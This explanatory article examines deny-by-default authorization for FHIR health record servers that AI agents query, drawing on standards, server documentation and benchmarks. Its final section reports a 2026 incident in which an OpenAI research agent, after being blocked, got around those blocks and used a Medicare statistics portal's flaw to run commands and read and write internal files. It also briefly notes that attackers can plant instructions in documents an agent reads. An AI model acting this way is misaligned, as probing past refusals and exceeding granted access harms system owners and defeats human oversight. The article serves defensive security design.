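# Deny-by-default authorization for AI agents that use health data

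## Health record servers and the AI agents that query them

A server that uses deny-by-default authorization refuses every request for data that no rule expressly permits. The alternative is to answer every request that no rule forbids. The choice has become more pressing for hospitals because the programs that request patient data are changing. A conventional app sends queries that its developers wrote in advance. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools or sending requests, and it chooses those requests itself.

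Clinicians already use language models with live patient records. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced connections that let clinicians query patient charts in ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). A European university hospital had earlier added an assistant to Epic, a commercial record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports that the assistant had 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations over five months. In the pilot before the hospital-wide launch, summarizing, finding information and drafting notes made up over 70% of interactions.

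### How FHIR divides up a record

An electronic health record holds what providers note about a patient over time. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* (Tiwari, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lists demographics, diagnoses, medications, progress notes, laboratory observations and vital signs among its contents. Early systems often stored records in a format specific to one hospital or vendor, and the standards body HL7 International has spent decades developing formats for moving records between systems. Its older standards exchange data as messages (HL7 v2) or whole documents (the Clinical Document Architecture). FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) instead divides the record into small units, each with its own web address.

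A health record server stores data as resources, each of which has a type. A Patient resource holds a person's name, birth date and contact details. An Observation holds one measurement or finding, such as a potassium level or a blood pressure. A MedicationRequest holds one medication order, and an AllergyIntolerance holds one allergy or intolerance. A data set can contain more than 10,000 resources, according to *LLMonFHIR*, in which Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a phone app they built to answer patients' questions about their own records.

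Resources refer to one another with pointers. An Observation contains a pointer such as Patient/123 instead of the patient's details, and software follows it to find out whose result it is. The Observation's own address, such as Observation/987, does not identify the patient, so a server has to check what the Observation refers to before deciding whether a client may see it.

In FHIR, a compartment is the set of resources that belong with one party. HL7's *Resource CompartmentDefinition*, from the ballot draft of FHIR's sixth release, describes compartments as a way to find related resources quickly and as a basis for access control. Particular links determine membership. For example, an allergy belongs to the compartment of Patient/123 if that patient is either its `patient` (the person who has the allergy) or its `asserter` (the person who vouches for the information). There are also compartments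 for encounters, practitioners, related persons, devices and groups.

A patient's compartment can include data about other patients. For example, if a mother reports her son's penicillin allergy and the hospital records her as the asserter under her own patient identity, Patient/123, the allergy falls into her compartment as well as his. A search of a compartment can also return resources from outside it if the client asks for linked resources. HL7 warns that compartment definitions may not be sufficient for access control, and it does not require servers to support them in full.

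### Reading and searching

Clients obtain resources by sending requests to web addresses. NIH's *Using the FHIR API to Access Data*, a training module for researchers, teaches the two basic forms. Each address begins with the server's own base address, which the lines below omit:

```
GET /Patient/123
GET /Observation?patient=123
```

The first line is a read, which names one resource by type and identifier. The server returns that resource, here the current demographic entry for patient 123. The second line is a search. It returns a Bundle, a resource that contains every match, here every Observation about patient 123. A server may split a long result into pages, each with a link to the next.

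The text after the question mark is a search parameter. A client can add parameters to request one kind of test or a range of dates, and it can also leave out the patient. `GET /Observation?code=718-7` uses the standard code for hemoglobin and doesn't specify a patient, so it requests every hemoglobin result on the server. Adding `&_include=Observation:patient` makes the Bundle also contain the Patient resource of each person tested, including names and contact details. The NIH module gives a query of this kind as an ordinary example, which it is for a researcher with a right to the data. But the query performs the same operation on the same type of resource as the search for patient 123, and differs only in its parameters.

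A FHIR server can support some or all of the operations that HL7 defines in the standard, which calls them "interactions". They include read, search, create, update, patch and delete, as well as a history of earlier versions and a batch that makes several changes in one request.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

A FHIR address does not specify who may use it. HL7 states that the FHIR standard "is not a security protocol". The standard recommends OAuth, a common web protocol for granting access, and leaves many other security decisions to the people who build and run servers, so two servers that follow it can give the same user different answers to the same query.

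Those people have to build two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request. *REST Server Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source FHIR server HAPI FHIR, describes it as typically a test of a password or a "bearer token", a string that the client sends with its request as proof of identity. Authorization establishes whether that user may perform the requested action. A nurse with a valid token passes authentication on every request she sends, but she still needs authorization to open the chart of a patient on another ward.

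An AI agent with valid credentials passes authentication whatever it queries, so authorization has to catch any request for too much data.

### From a request in words to a FHIR query

A language model on its own produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a set of arguments, and runs it in a loop. The model reads the task and outputs a tool call. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another call or gives its final answer. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) used such a loop, about 300 lines of code, to test how well models do physicians' work on a FHIR server.

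One of their runs shows what the server receives. The task, written in plain English, gives the agent the role of an endocrinologist. A patient with adrenal insufficiency has written to report fatigue and a racing heart, and the agent must review her history, judge whether her hydrocortisone dose is adequate and write a plan. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, first looked up the patient by her record number. It then requested her conditions, active medication orders, 50 laboratory results, vital signs and social history. After reading those, it searched for cortisol, sodium and potassium by their standard codes, then tried a series of diagnosis codes for conditions that might explain the adrenal problem.

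The task did not specify those queries, so the model had to guess, and some of its guesses were poor. A search for conditions with the code E03 returned an empty Bundle even though the patient's chart contained E03.9, a form of hypothyroidism, presumably because the server matched only complete codes. An empty Bundle is therefore weak evidence that the patient lacks the condition.

A conventional app sends predictable queries. When a nurse opens its medication screen, the app sends the same search for MedicationRequest resources each time, with the patient's identifier already filled in. Its developers can list every query that the screens generate and test each one against the server. If the server would also answer a broader query, ordinary use may never reveal it, because no screen sends that query. Developers can't make such a list for an agent. On the same 100 tasks, Liu and colleagues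 recorded an average of 16 tool calls per task for Claude Opus 4.7 and 42 for Kimi-K2.6.

Designers can limit an agent's choices. Schmiedmayer and colleagues' phone app obtains the user's own records through Apple's health software, filters them, and gives the model a list of entries to pick from. The model never contacts a hospital server, so it cannot request another person's chart, whatever it generates.

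Other designs give the model broader access, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of offering tools and data to language models, makes them easier to build. An MCP server is a program that gives the model a set of tools and turns each tool call into a request to, in this case, the FHIR server. Ehtesham, Singh and Kumar (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs*, contrast this with earlier integrations, in which developers coded each connection by hand. Their framework needs little more than a configuration file with the FHIR server's address and access credentials. Once the user has picked a patient, the agent fetches conditions, medications, observations and procedures, and the model writes a summary for a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. They evaluated the framework on synthetic records.

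MCP adds convenience and a standard place to put tools. It does not by itself limit which requests the FHIR server will answer, because each request carries whatever credentials are in the configuration file. The software that offers the tools (the tool layer) and the server that holds the records (the data layer) can each check permissions, and a developer may build checks into both or neither.

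### What PhysicianBench gives its agents

PhysicianBench is a useful guide to what current agents can work with. Each task runs on its own copy of the HAPI FHIR server, loaded with one patient's record. The agent has 14 tools:

- Nine search tools cover demographics, conditions, laboratory results, vital signs, social history, medication orders, procedures, clinical notes and service requests.
- Four tools create resources: medication orders, service requests (for tests and referrals), appointments and messages.
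- One tool writes files, such as the finished care plan.

No tool updates or deletes an existing resource, and none searches AllergyIntolerance.

The 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician asks a specialist a question and the specialist reviews the chart and writes back. They span 21 specialties and include interpreting results, prescribing, planning treatment and investigating a suspected disease. The patient records are real Stanford records that the researchers de-identified and altered further. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The benchmark has 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of that task's checkpoints.

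The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% in all three of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at 31.7%, and the best open-source model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reached 18.7%. Clinical reasoning accounted for about half of the failed checkpoints, failures to act for 19%, and data retrieval for only 12%. When agents failed to act, it was often because they named the right order in their notes but never created it.

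These scores are already dated. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues' leaderboard still ranked GPT-5.5 first and listed no later models. Another benchmark from that month, *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), adds conversations with physicians and simulated patients to FHIR tool use and also found the strongest models far from reliable. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, have come out since, so 46% is best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

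*SimEHR*, a November 2026 preview from HealthRex, the group behind PhysicianBench, has Opus 5.5 work through simulated record screens with a mouse and keyboard, as a clinician would. Such an agent doesn't write FHIR queries, and what it can reach depends on what the screens offer.

PhysicianBench's checkpoints grade retrieval, reasoning, orders and documentation, but none tests whether the agent kept to records it had a right to see. Running the benchmark with newer models would not fix this. The setup also makes violations hard to detect because, with only one patient on the server, a search that names no patient returns the same person's data as a search that does.

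### An agent that prepares a medication summary

A hospital might use a more modest agent than the ones in PhysicianBench to prepare a medication summary for one patient, Patient/123. A clinician requests the summary in a sentence, the agent collects the data and writes a page, and the clinician reads it before the patient's clinic visit. This is close to the everyday use that Yuksel describes. It also resembles what Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, calls an "AI Resident", a bounded agent that prepares low-risk work for a clinician to review.

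The agent needs to read and search four types of resource. Its requests might look like this:

| Resource type | A typical request | Use in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | `GET /Patient/123` | Name, age and sex |
| MedicationRequest | `GET /MedicationRequest?patient=123&status=active` | Current drugs and doses |
| AllergyIntolerance | `GET /AllergyIntolerance?patient=123` | Drugs to avoid |
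| Observation | `GET /Observation?patient=123&category=laboratory` | Results that bear on dosing, such as kidney function |

These are only the likely requests. The agent may also search for a single laboratory test by its code or reread an order to check a dose, and it may do the same job in a different sequence another day.

Even an agent with access to everything it needs can leave things out. When five physicians put the same questions to LLMonFHIR, which ran on a GPT-4 model now several generations old, about 20% of its summaries of a patient's conditions left out some conditions. In a medication summary, omitting an allergy is dangerous. If the allergy section is blank, the clinician cannot tell from the summary whether the patient has no allergies, the agent missed them, or the server withheld them.

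The agent does not need clinical notes, billing data or data on any patient other than 123, and it does not need to create, change or delete anything in the record. The FHIR standard does not enforce these limits, so the hospital has to enforce them through the rules it writes for the agent and its choice of whether the agent acts as the clinician or under its own account.

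## The default decision: what happens when no rule applies

A hospital's rules for its medication-summary agent cover a handful of requests, but the agent can send many others. The default decision is what the server does with a request that no rule matches.

Let q be a request, which consists of a role (who is asking), an operation, a resource type and details such as search parameters. Let R be the set of rules on the server. Then:

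```
decide(q, R) = what the matching rules decide,   if any rule in R matches q
decide(q, R) = d,                                if no rule in R matches q
```

Here d is the default decision, either permit or deny, which somebody has to choose before the first request arrives. The choice determines the effect of a mistake in R. If d is deny and an administrator accidentally deletes a permission, the server refuses requests it used to answer. Accidentally deleting a prohibition when d is permit makes the server answer requests it used to refuse. With no rules at all, the server applies d to every request.

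### No rule, a prohibition or an error

A server may refuse a request because no rule matched, because a rule expressly forbids it, or because a check failed with an error. XACML, a standard language for access policies, keeps these apart. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), one component evaluates the policy and returns one of four outcomes. Another component, the enforcement point, guards the data and acts on the outcome. The standard describes a "deny-biased" and a "permit-biased" enforcement point:

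| Outcome | Example for the medication-summary agent | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | It reads a medication order, and a rule allows this | Grants | Grants |
| Deny | It tries to delete the order, and a rule forbids all deletions | Refuses | Refuses |
| NotApplicable | It reads an insurance claim, and no rule mentions claims | Refuses | Grants |
| Indeterminate | It reads an order, but the lookup of the order's patient fails | Refuses | Grants |

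XACML also defines a "base" enforcement point but doesn't specify how it should handle NotApplicable and Indeterminate. A hospital therefore can't infer a product's default just because it supports XACML. The February 2026 draft of XACML's successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0*, keeps the four outcomes.

An XACML request can be NotApplicable even when a rule covers it. Each rule has a target, which defines the requests it is about, and may also have a condition. If the condition is false, the outcome is NotApplicable, not Deny. Suppose the only rule lets the agent read medication orders if they belong to patient 123. A request for patient 456's orders is then NotApplicable, and a permit-biased enforcement point grants it, so the rule restricts nothing. Fire Arrow, a commercial FHIR server, handles this differently. Its rules match on role, resource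 type and operation alone. A validator then checks the particular record, and if the check fails, the server refuses the request without applying the default.

Deny by default does not guarantee that a server fails closed, meaning that it refuses access whenever it cannot complete a check or analyze a request. A missing fact can make a rule grant access when it should not. OASIS gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the system that stores credit data is down, the policy may grant access to someone who is one. A hospital could make the same mistake with a rule that permits access unless a record has a "restricted" label. By default, XACML treats a missing label as an empty list of labels, so the rule permits access. The deny default is not used, because a rule applied. The policy writer can prevent this by marking the label as required, so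 that its absence produces a result of Indeterminate.

The three kinds of refusal also call for different responses. If no rule matched, an administrator has to decide whether to write one. If a rule prohibited the request, it may be working as intended. If there was an error, a technician has to fix it. But the client often can't distinguish these cases, because Fire Arrow normally returns only a generic "403 Forbidden". Fire Arrow's *Authorization Debug Mode* describes a mode that lists every rule the server considered. The list can end with "No matching rule found. Default validator 'Forbidden' applied." That would help an agent's developer, but Fire Arrow advises against using the mode in production because the list could also help an attacker.

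### Setting the default on a FHIR server

In three FHIR servers the default takes a line or less. These lines come from the makers' documentation and show how the products should behave, not how hospitals have configured them:

```
Fire Arrow    default-validator: Forbidden
OctoFHIR      default_decision = "deny"
HAPI FHIR     new AuthorizationInterceptor(PolicyEnum.DENY)
```

In Fire Arrow, the server applies a default validator when no rule matches. The `Forbidden` validator rejects everything, and Fire Arrow's *Forbidden* recommends it as the default because administrators add new resource types and forget to write rules for them. The opposite validator, `Allowed`, is meant for harmless reference data such as code lists. As a default, it would give any logged-in user access to every resource type that has no rule, and Fire Arrow's *Allowed* advises never using it that way except on a deliberately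 open server.

An inconsistency in Fire Arrow's documentation also shows why the default matters. *Authorization Concepts* puts the rules under a setting named `rules`, while the pages on individual validators call it `validation-rules`. If a server recognizes only one of these names and ignores the other, an administrator who copies the wrong one has a server with no rules. The mistake is noticed quickly if the default is `Forbidden`, because every user is locked out, but it can go unnoticed if the default is `Allowed`, because the server allows every request and appears to work.

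OctoFHIR uses policies that return allow, deny or abstain. An abstention resembles NotApplicable in that the policy makes no decision and the server moves on to the next one. If no policy returns allow or deny, the default decision applies. OctoFHIR's *Access Policies* calls "deny" the secure default and gives an example of how one careless policy can defeat it. The policy is written for Observations but ends by allowing everything else, so it grants access to every other resource type and the default is never applied. Policies can be short scripts, with a suggested time limit of 100 milliseconds. The documentation does not specify whether a script that times out counts as a denial or an abstention. If it counts as an abstention, a prohibition that times out would leave an earlier policy's permission in force.

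HAPI FHIR is a software library that supplies building blocks instead of a finished security layer. HAPI FHIR's *Authorization Interceptor* describes one of them, a component that checks requests against rules. The developer can set its default to deny or end the list of rules with `denyAll()`. If nobody adds this component or another check, the server has no authorization, so its default is effectively permissive.

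HAPI's component checks most writes before they happen, but it checks reads afterwards. The server fetches the data, compares the response with the rules, and aborts the request if the response contains anything they don't permit. The server can therefore do some work for an unauthorized request before refusing it, but checking the response means the default also covers data that a request pulls in indirectly. For example, if the rules permit an agent to see Observations but not Patients, the server refuses a search for hemoglobin results that also asks for each patient's details.

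The default can also be written as a rule. HL7's *Overriding*, part of a draft guide to writing access policies in FHIR, begins its sample policies with a rule that denies everyone and lets any later permission override it. OASIS likewise recommends a catch-all prohibition in place of NotApplicable. Under either scheme, a request that no other rule covers gets the same outcome as one that a rule specifically forbids. The HL7 draft still lists as an open issue how default allow and default deny should relate to a patient's consent or dissent.

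Permissive defaults are common outside health care. OASIS notes that many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit. The API gateway apiman, which sits in front of other web services, originally let through requests that matched none of its rules. Its developers later added an option to deny them, which Wittmann had requested in *Authorization Policy*.

### Eight combinations out of 1,740

The medication-summary agent shows how many decisions are left to the default. Fire Arrow has 12 operations. Five are read, search, create, update and delete. Two are versions of read and search that use GraphQL, an alternative query language. The rest cover subscriptions, file uploads, access tokens and batches of changes.

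HL7's *ResourceType* lists 148 types for FHIR's fourth release (R4), the version in the examples here. Two of them, Resource and DomainResource, are abstract templates for the others. A third, Parameters, only passes information into and out of operations and has no web address. That leaves 145 types, so a single role has 12 operations × 145 types = 1,740 combinations.

The agent needs to read and search Patient, MedicationRequest, AllergyIntolerance and Observation, which is eight combinations of resource type and operation. The default applies to the other 1,732, or 99.5% of the total.

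Many of those combinations have no practical meaning. For example, nobody uploads a file to an Observation, and a batch of changes has no single type. Without the five specialized operations, there are still 7 × 145 = 1,015 combinations, of which the agent needs eight. Not all of the rest are dangerous, since many types hold code lists or technical definitions and no patient data, so the number of combinations the rules don't cover isn't a measure of risk.

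With a permissive default, the hospital would have to prohibit everything it wanted to keep from the agent. It wouldn't need 1,732 separate rules, because some products allow broad ones. In OctoFHIR, one policy can block deletions for every type. But narrow prohibitions leave other ways to reach the same data. A sample rule in Fire Arrow's documentation forbids patients to `read` AuditEvent resources, which record who did what on the server. On a server with a permissive default, a patient could still get the same entries through `search`, `graphql-read` or `graphql-search`, because each operation needs its own rule.

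### The argument for refusing

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for designing protection into computers, and named online medical information systems among those that needed it. One principle, "fail-safe defaults," is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. They offered the eight principles as lessons of experience and as warnings, not as absolute rules.

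Fire Arrow describes its deny default as following the principle of least privilege, but Saltzer and Schroeder list least privilege separately from fail-safe defaults. Least privilege means that a program has only the permissions its job requires. A server that refuses every unmatched request satisfies fail-safe defaults, but it violates least privilege if one of its rules lets the summary agent read every chart in the hospital.

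For a server that agents query, the argument for deny by default runs as follows:

1. Designers cannot list every harmful request.
2. Agents send requests that nobody foresaw.
3. People report wrongful refusals, but wrongful grants go unnoticed.
4. So the server should refuse any request that no rule permits.

#### Can designers list every harmful request?

Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorized use a "negative" requirement. To prove that a system meets it, a designer has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

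An administrator could review all 1,740 combinations of operation and type, but whether a search of Observation is harmful depends on whose results it returns, and no list can cover every possible set of parameters. The same request can also be written in several ways. OASIS points out that web addresses allow characters to appear as numeric codes and the same path to take different forms. A permissive server grants a request if the prohibition misses one of these spellings, while a deny-by-default server refuses a legitimate request if the permission misses one.

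Lists of exclusions also go out of date. In an example from OASIS, everyone in an engineering department may change the source code except secretaries. The department merges with another, where people in the same job are called administrative assistants, and the rule now lets them change the code.

Deny by default blocks any request that no permission covers, but designers also cannot foresee every harmful request that a permission does cover. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls and has a core that carries mathematical proofs. If the policy leaves out a requirement, the monitor still "cannot enforce the missing rule". Deny by default therefore does not protect against a forgotten limit on an existing permission.

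#### Do agents send requests that nobody foresaw?

They do, as the guessed diagnosis codes in PhysicianBench showed. Those guesses were harmless because the agent was searching the right patient's chart, so this behavior is not necessarily dangerous. The danger is clearer when someone is steering the agent. *Agenra* assumes that an attacker can plant instructions in documents, messages or tool results, which in a hospital could include a patient's message or a scanned letter.

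According to OASIS, a permissive default may be safe in a closed environment where every application is certain to use the exact syntax the policies are written for. Conventional apps come close to meeting this condition, but agents do not.

A developer can restore some of that predictability by giving the agent only a few narrow tools. The same default then applies to the tools themselves. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that checks tool calls on a separate machine from the agent's, and its shipped configuration blocks any tool that the policy does not name.

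Deny by default refuses all unforeseen requests, including useful ones. For example, an agent might try to search MedicationStatement resources, which FHIR uses to record drugs that a patient reports taking. The search could reveal a drug that no clinician at the hospital ordered, but it is refused because MedicationStatement is not among the four resource types on the agent's list.

#### Do people notice refusals and miss grants?

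Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block legitimate requests, which users quickly notice, while a mistake in a rule that denies access tends to let requests through and may never be noticed in normal use.

Developers sometimes notice refusals and ask about them on forums. In *Update conditional in Rule builder*, shekar (2021) described testing a HAPI rule for a type of update and asked about the resulting message, "Access denied by default policy (no applicable rules)". Someone replied within eight hours. Such posts are anecdotes from people who were testing rules and looking for errors, and they can't show how many wrongful grants nobody noticed.

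The 1975 argument that refusals will be "quickly detected" is weaker when the client is an agent, because it depends on a user who wants the data and complains when it doesn't come. An agent that is refused the allergy list may try another query or finish the summary without one, and a reader can't tell from a blank allergy section that access was refused. Somebody has to build a way to detect these refusals. In emergency care, even a refusal that a clinician notices at once may cause too long a delay.

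A hospital can find wrongful grants by logging every request and reviewing the log. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted this approach because an attacker who has broken in may also be able to erase the traces. An agent that only requests too much access is easier to catch, provided that it cannot alter the log and that someone reads the log.

#### How much the conclusion depends on costs

Even if all three premises hold, deny by default is the better choice only if wrongful grants cost enough. Let p be the share of unmatched requests that are harmful, G the cost of granting a harmful one and F the cost of refusing a useful one. Refusing is better when

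```
p × G > (1 − p) × F
```

If one unmatched request in 100 is harmful, refusing by default is better only when a wrongful grant does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That is often plausible for patient records. A disclosure can't be undone, and an unnoticed gap in the rules can expose data for months, while a reported refusal causes a delay and requires a new rule. On a server that holds only public code lists, a wrongful grant does almost no harm, so a permissive default does little harm either. The case for refusing is weakest where wrongful refusals do a lot of harm and nobody reports them, so a hospital that denies by default has good reason to make its agents report refusals.

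### Resource types that arrive after the rules

FHIR R4 has 146 non-abstract resource types, including Parameters, and according to HL7, R5 has 157. A hospital that upgrades its server from R4 to R5 therefore acquires types that its existing rules don't cover. A permissive default opens these types from the first day, while deny by default blocks everyone, including legitimate users, until someone writes a rule.

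Renaming a resource type causes a subtler problem. DeviceUseStatement, which records a patient's use of a medical device in FHIR R4, became DeviceUsage in R5. A rule that denies access to DeviceUseStatement would not match the new name, so a server that allows access by default would begin to release the data.

Deny by default blocks access to new resource types only if the permissions name the types they cover. HAPI's documentation has a sample rule that lets a user read `allResources()` in one patient's compartment. Such a rule is shorter than a list of types, but it also covers any type that a later release adds to the compartment. If that type contained genetic results, the summary agent could read them without anyone deciding that it should. The hospital can avoid this by listing the agent's four types.

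### The server's description of itself

A FHIR server describes what it supports in a CapabilityStatement, a resource at `/metadata` that lists the available resource types, operations and search parameters. The statement contains no patient data, and an agent can use it to look up search parameters instead of guessing them. A strict default still refuses requests for it unless a rule allows them.

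An ordinary read rule may not be enough to permit access to a server's CapabilityStatement. In *Other operations & authorization interceptor question*, Fadeley (2020) describes a HAPI rule that allowed clients to read CapabilityStatement resources. It did not work because HAPI treats the request as a separate operation called "metadata", not as a read. Fadeley considered detecting such requests in code and returning a rule that allowed everything. With that workaround, a mistake in the detection could have exposed far more than the CapabilityStatement. Eighteen minutes after posting the question, Fadeley found that HAPI has a dedicated `metadata()` rule.

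None of Fire Arrow's 12 operations covers the server's description at `/metadata`, so the 1,740 combinations do not cover every request a server can receive. An administrator who sets the default to deny should test `/metadata` separately, both with and without a login.

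## Permissive defaults and what agents have done with them

A server can be open even though nobody ever set its default decision to "permit". It may not ask for a login, or it may log every visitor in as a guest. It may check who users are but not which records they request, or treat a blank setting as the absence of any restriction. These permissive defaults differ in whom they let in. Suppose a hospital's FHIR server has no other protection and receives the search for every hemoglobin result, `GET /Observation?code=718-7`:

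| Permissive default | Who can get every patient's results |
|---|---|
| No login required | Anyone who can connect to the server |
| Automatic guest access | Anyone who can connect, under a shared guest identity |
| A login that opens every record | Anyone with an account, including a patient |
| An empty setting read as full access | Any user whose list of permitted patients is empty |

### Open doors and guest accounts

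Requiring no login is reasonable for published statistics but becomes dangerous when the same server also holds something its owner did not mean to publish.

Automatic guest access is easier to overlook than no login at all. Because the server has a login page, an administrator may assume that the data behind it is protected, but visitors who supply no password get a session anyway. If the product counts guests as logged in, a rule written for "any logged-in user" applies to anyone on the internet. The advantage of guest access is that an administrator can write rules for the guest role. A guest limited to running ten published reports poses little risk if the server refuses everything the rules don't explicitly allow.

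### A login that opens every record

Some servers authenticate users carefully but don't check which records each user is allowed to read. A patient's app logs in and requests `/Patient/123`, the patient's own record. If the same access token also works for `/Patient/124`, any patient can read any other patient's data. The app may never send the second request, so its users see nothing wrong.

Security researcher Alissa Knight found this fault in health apps years before agents were common. In *Playing with FHIR* (2021), Knight reported testing three live FHIR interfaces, which served 48 apps. All three let one patient's credentials retrieve other patients' data, and a single patient login could reach about four million patient and clinician records. Three interfaces are too few to show how common the fault was or is, and Approov, which sells mobile app security, sponsored the work. But the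 tests show that using FHIR and requiring a login are not enough to keep patients from seeing each other's records.

Knight set out to find such faults. Since then, agents have started to encounter them during ordinary tasks, and sometimes to use them.

### An empty list that means everything

The fourth permissive default can arise from code that looks careful. HAPI FHIR's *Search Narrowing Interceptor* describes a component that adds conditions to a search before it runs, so that the search covers only records the user may see. For each request, the hospital's own code supplies a list of permitted patients. The sample code has three cases, which depend on the token the client sends:

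```
First token        new AuthorizedList().addCompartment("Patient/123")

.addCompartment("Patient/456")
Second token       new AuthorizedList()
Any other token    throw new AuthenticationException("Unknown bearer token")
```

The first user can search the compartments of two patients. The second user's list is empty, and according to a comment in the code, this user "has access to everything".

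Let M be the set of resources that match a search, L the user's list and C(L) the resources in the compartments on that list. The search then returns:

```
M ∩ C(L),   if L has at least one entry
M,          if L is empty
```

Here, an empty list of permitted patients gives access to every patient, whereas in ordinary set logic it would give access to none. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 patients and builds each nurse's list from her current assignments. As a nurse goes from two patients to one, the number of charts she can search also drops from two to one, but when her shift ends and her list is empty, she can search all 50,000.

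If the system that stores ward assignments is down and the hospital's code returns an empty list instead of an error, every user's searches become unrestricted. A new account for the medication-summary agent would also have unrestricted searches until somebody assigned it a patient. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a search that specifies patient 123 returns the right data whether or not the server restricts it. The problem appears only when the agent searches without specifying a patient.

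HAPI's makers designed this component to work alongside the one that checks responses against rules. If that component denies by default and no rule permits the other patients' data, it blocks the response, and the empty list does no harm. The danger is greatest for a hospital that uses narrowing alone. The hospital's developers can also raise an error whenever the list is empty, as the sample does for an unknown token, and explicitly mark users who should have full access.

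### The Medicare statistics portal

In the best-documented case of an agent getting into a health data system in 2026, an OpenAI agent used a public website in June to reach files that were not public. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which produces reports on the use and cost of services under Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

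The government, a news outlet and OpenAI have described the event differently. Anthony Albanese said that on June 18 OpenAI's researchers had set an internal model to research public spending on medicine (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The agent was repeatedly blocked but "found a way around those blocks" and reached public and non-public files in the portal. It also wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said there was no evidence that the incident had affected any individual.

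A day later, Recorded Future News published a more skeptical account, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026). Martin examined archived copies of the website. The portal had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also enabled guest access, and the site's published code sent anyone who used the statistics service to the guest address. The agent might therefore have gone where the site directed it. Martin also suggested innocent explanations for the other details. The same code may have revealed the internal file names, and the files the agent wrote may have been chart images, which the portal had long saved to a temporary folder whenever a visitor requested a chart. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

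OpenAI gave its own description in a September email to Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email, which ABC News had obtained, in a timeline based on almost 100 pages of messages that a minister presented to parliament on November 23. According to OpenAI, the model discovered that it could submit commands through the portal's public reporting interface without a login, and the server would run them. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

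#### Which account fits the evidence

The email contradicts part of Martin's explanation. The agent created a test file and then read it back, which is not a by-product of drawing a chart. Services Australia's security team also confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a vulnerability, so the agent did more than follow the site's directions.

But the archived code and the email are compatible. Guest access would explain why the agent needed no password to use the reporting interface, and the vulnerability would explain how it got from there to internal files. This is the most likely explanation, but it is still an inference, because neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote.

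It is also unclear where the agent met the blocks that Albanese described. Information Age reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate agency, and then turned to the Medicare portal. Some or all of the blocks may have been at the Institute. If so, those blocks worked, and the agent moved on to a site that was easier to get into.

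#### Dates and delays

Albanese dated the incident to June 18, while the documents put it at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19. Both dates are correct because the documents use Australian Eastern Standard Time, which is ten hours ahead of UTC. The breach took place at around 6 to 7 p.m. UTC on June 18, which was daytime in the United States. The press conference also has two dates because Albanese spoke in New York on the evening of September 23, which was already September 24 in Australia.

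Nobody noticed the breach for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" retrospectively. The company emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public on September 10, 83 days after the breach. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

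This case strongly supports the claim that wrongful grants go unnoticed. The portal's owner learned of this one only because the agent's developer reported it. A security researcher pointed out in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) that OpenAI had not seen its own agent's activity in real time either, and that companies with fewer resources should not assume they would see theirs.

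#### What it means for health records

The incident shows that an agent with a harmless research task may keep looking for other ways in after being refused access. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI's researchers asked it to break into anything. But the model was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a released product would do the same.

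This case is weaker evidence about authorization rules because the agent was an outsider, whereas the medication-summary agent is an authorized client with credentials and a legitimate reason to query the server. The portal held statistics, and no patient-level records are known to have been exposed.

Deny by default may not stop a client from exploiting a vulnerability, because it governs only requests that the server recognizes as requests for data. If a flaw lets a client make the server run instructions, those instructions may bypass the authorization check, however good its rules are. A stricter default might still have helped. If guests could have run only a fixed list of reports, with every other input refused, the agent would have had fewer inputs to try. Whether this would have blocked the flaw depends on where it was in the software, which neither OpenAI nor Services Australia has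 published.

Requiring a login would have been a cruder remedy. It might have kept the agent out, but it would also have made the statistics harder to access for the people the government publishes them for.

#### The government's review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the incident. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported by set deadlines, including cases in which a model misbehaves without anyone intending harm.

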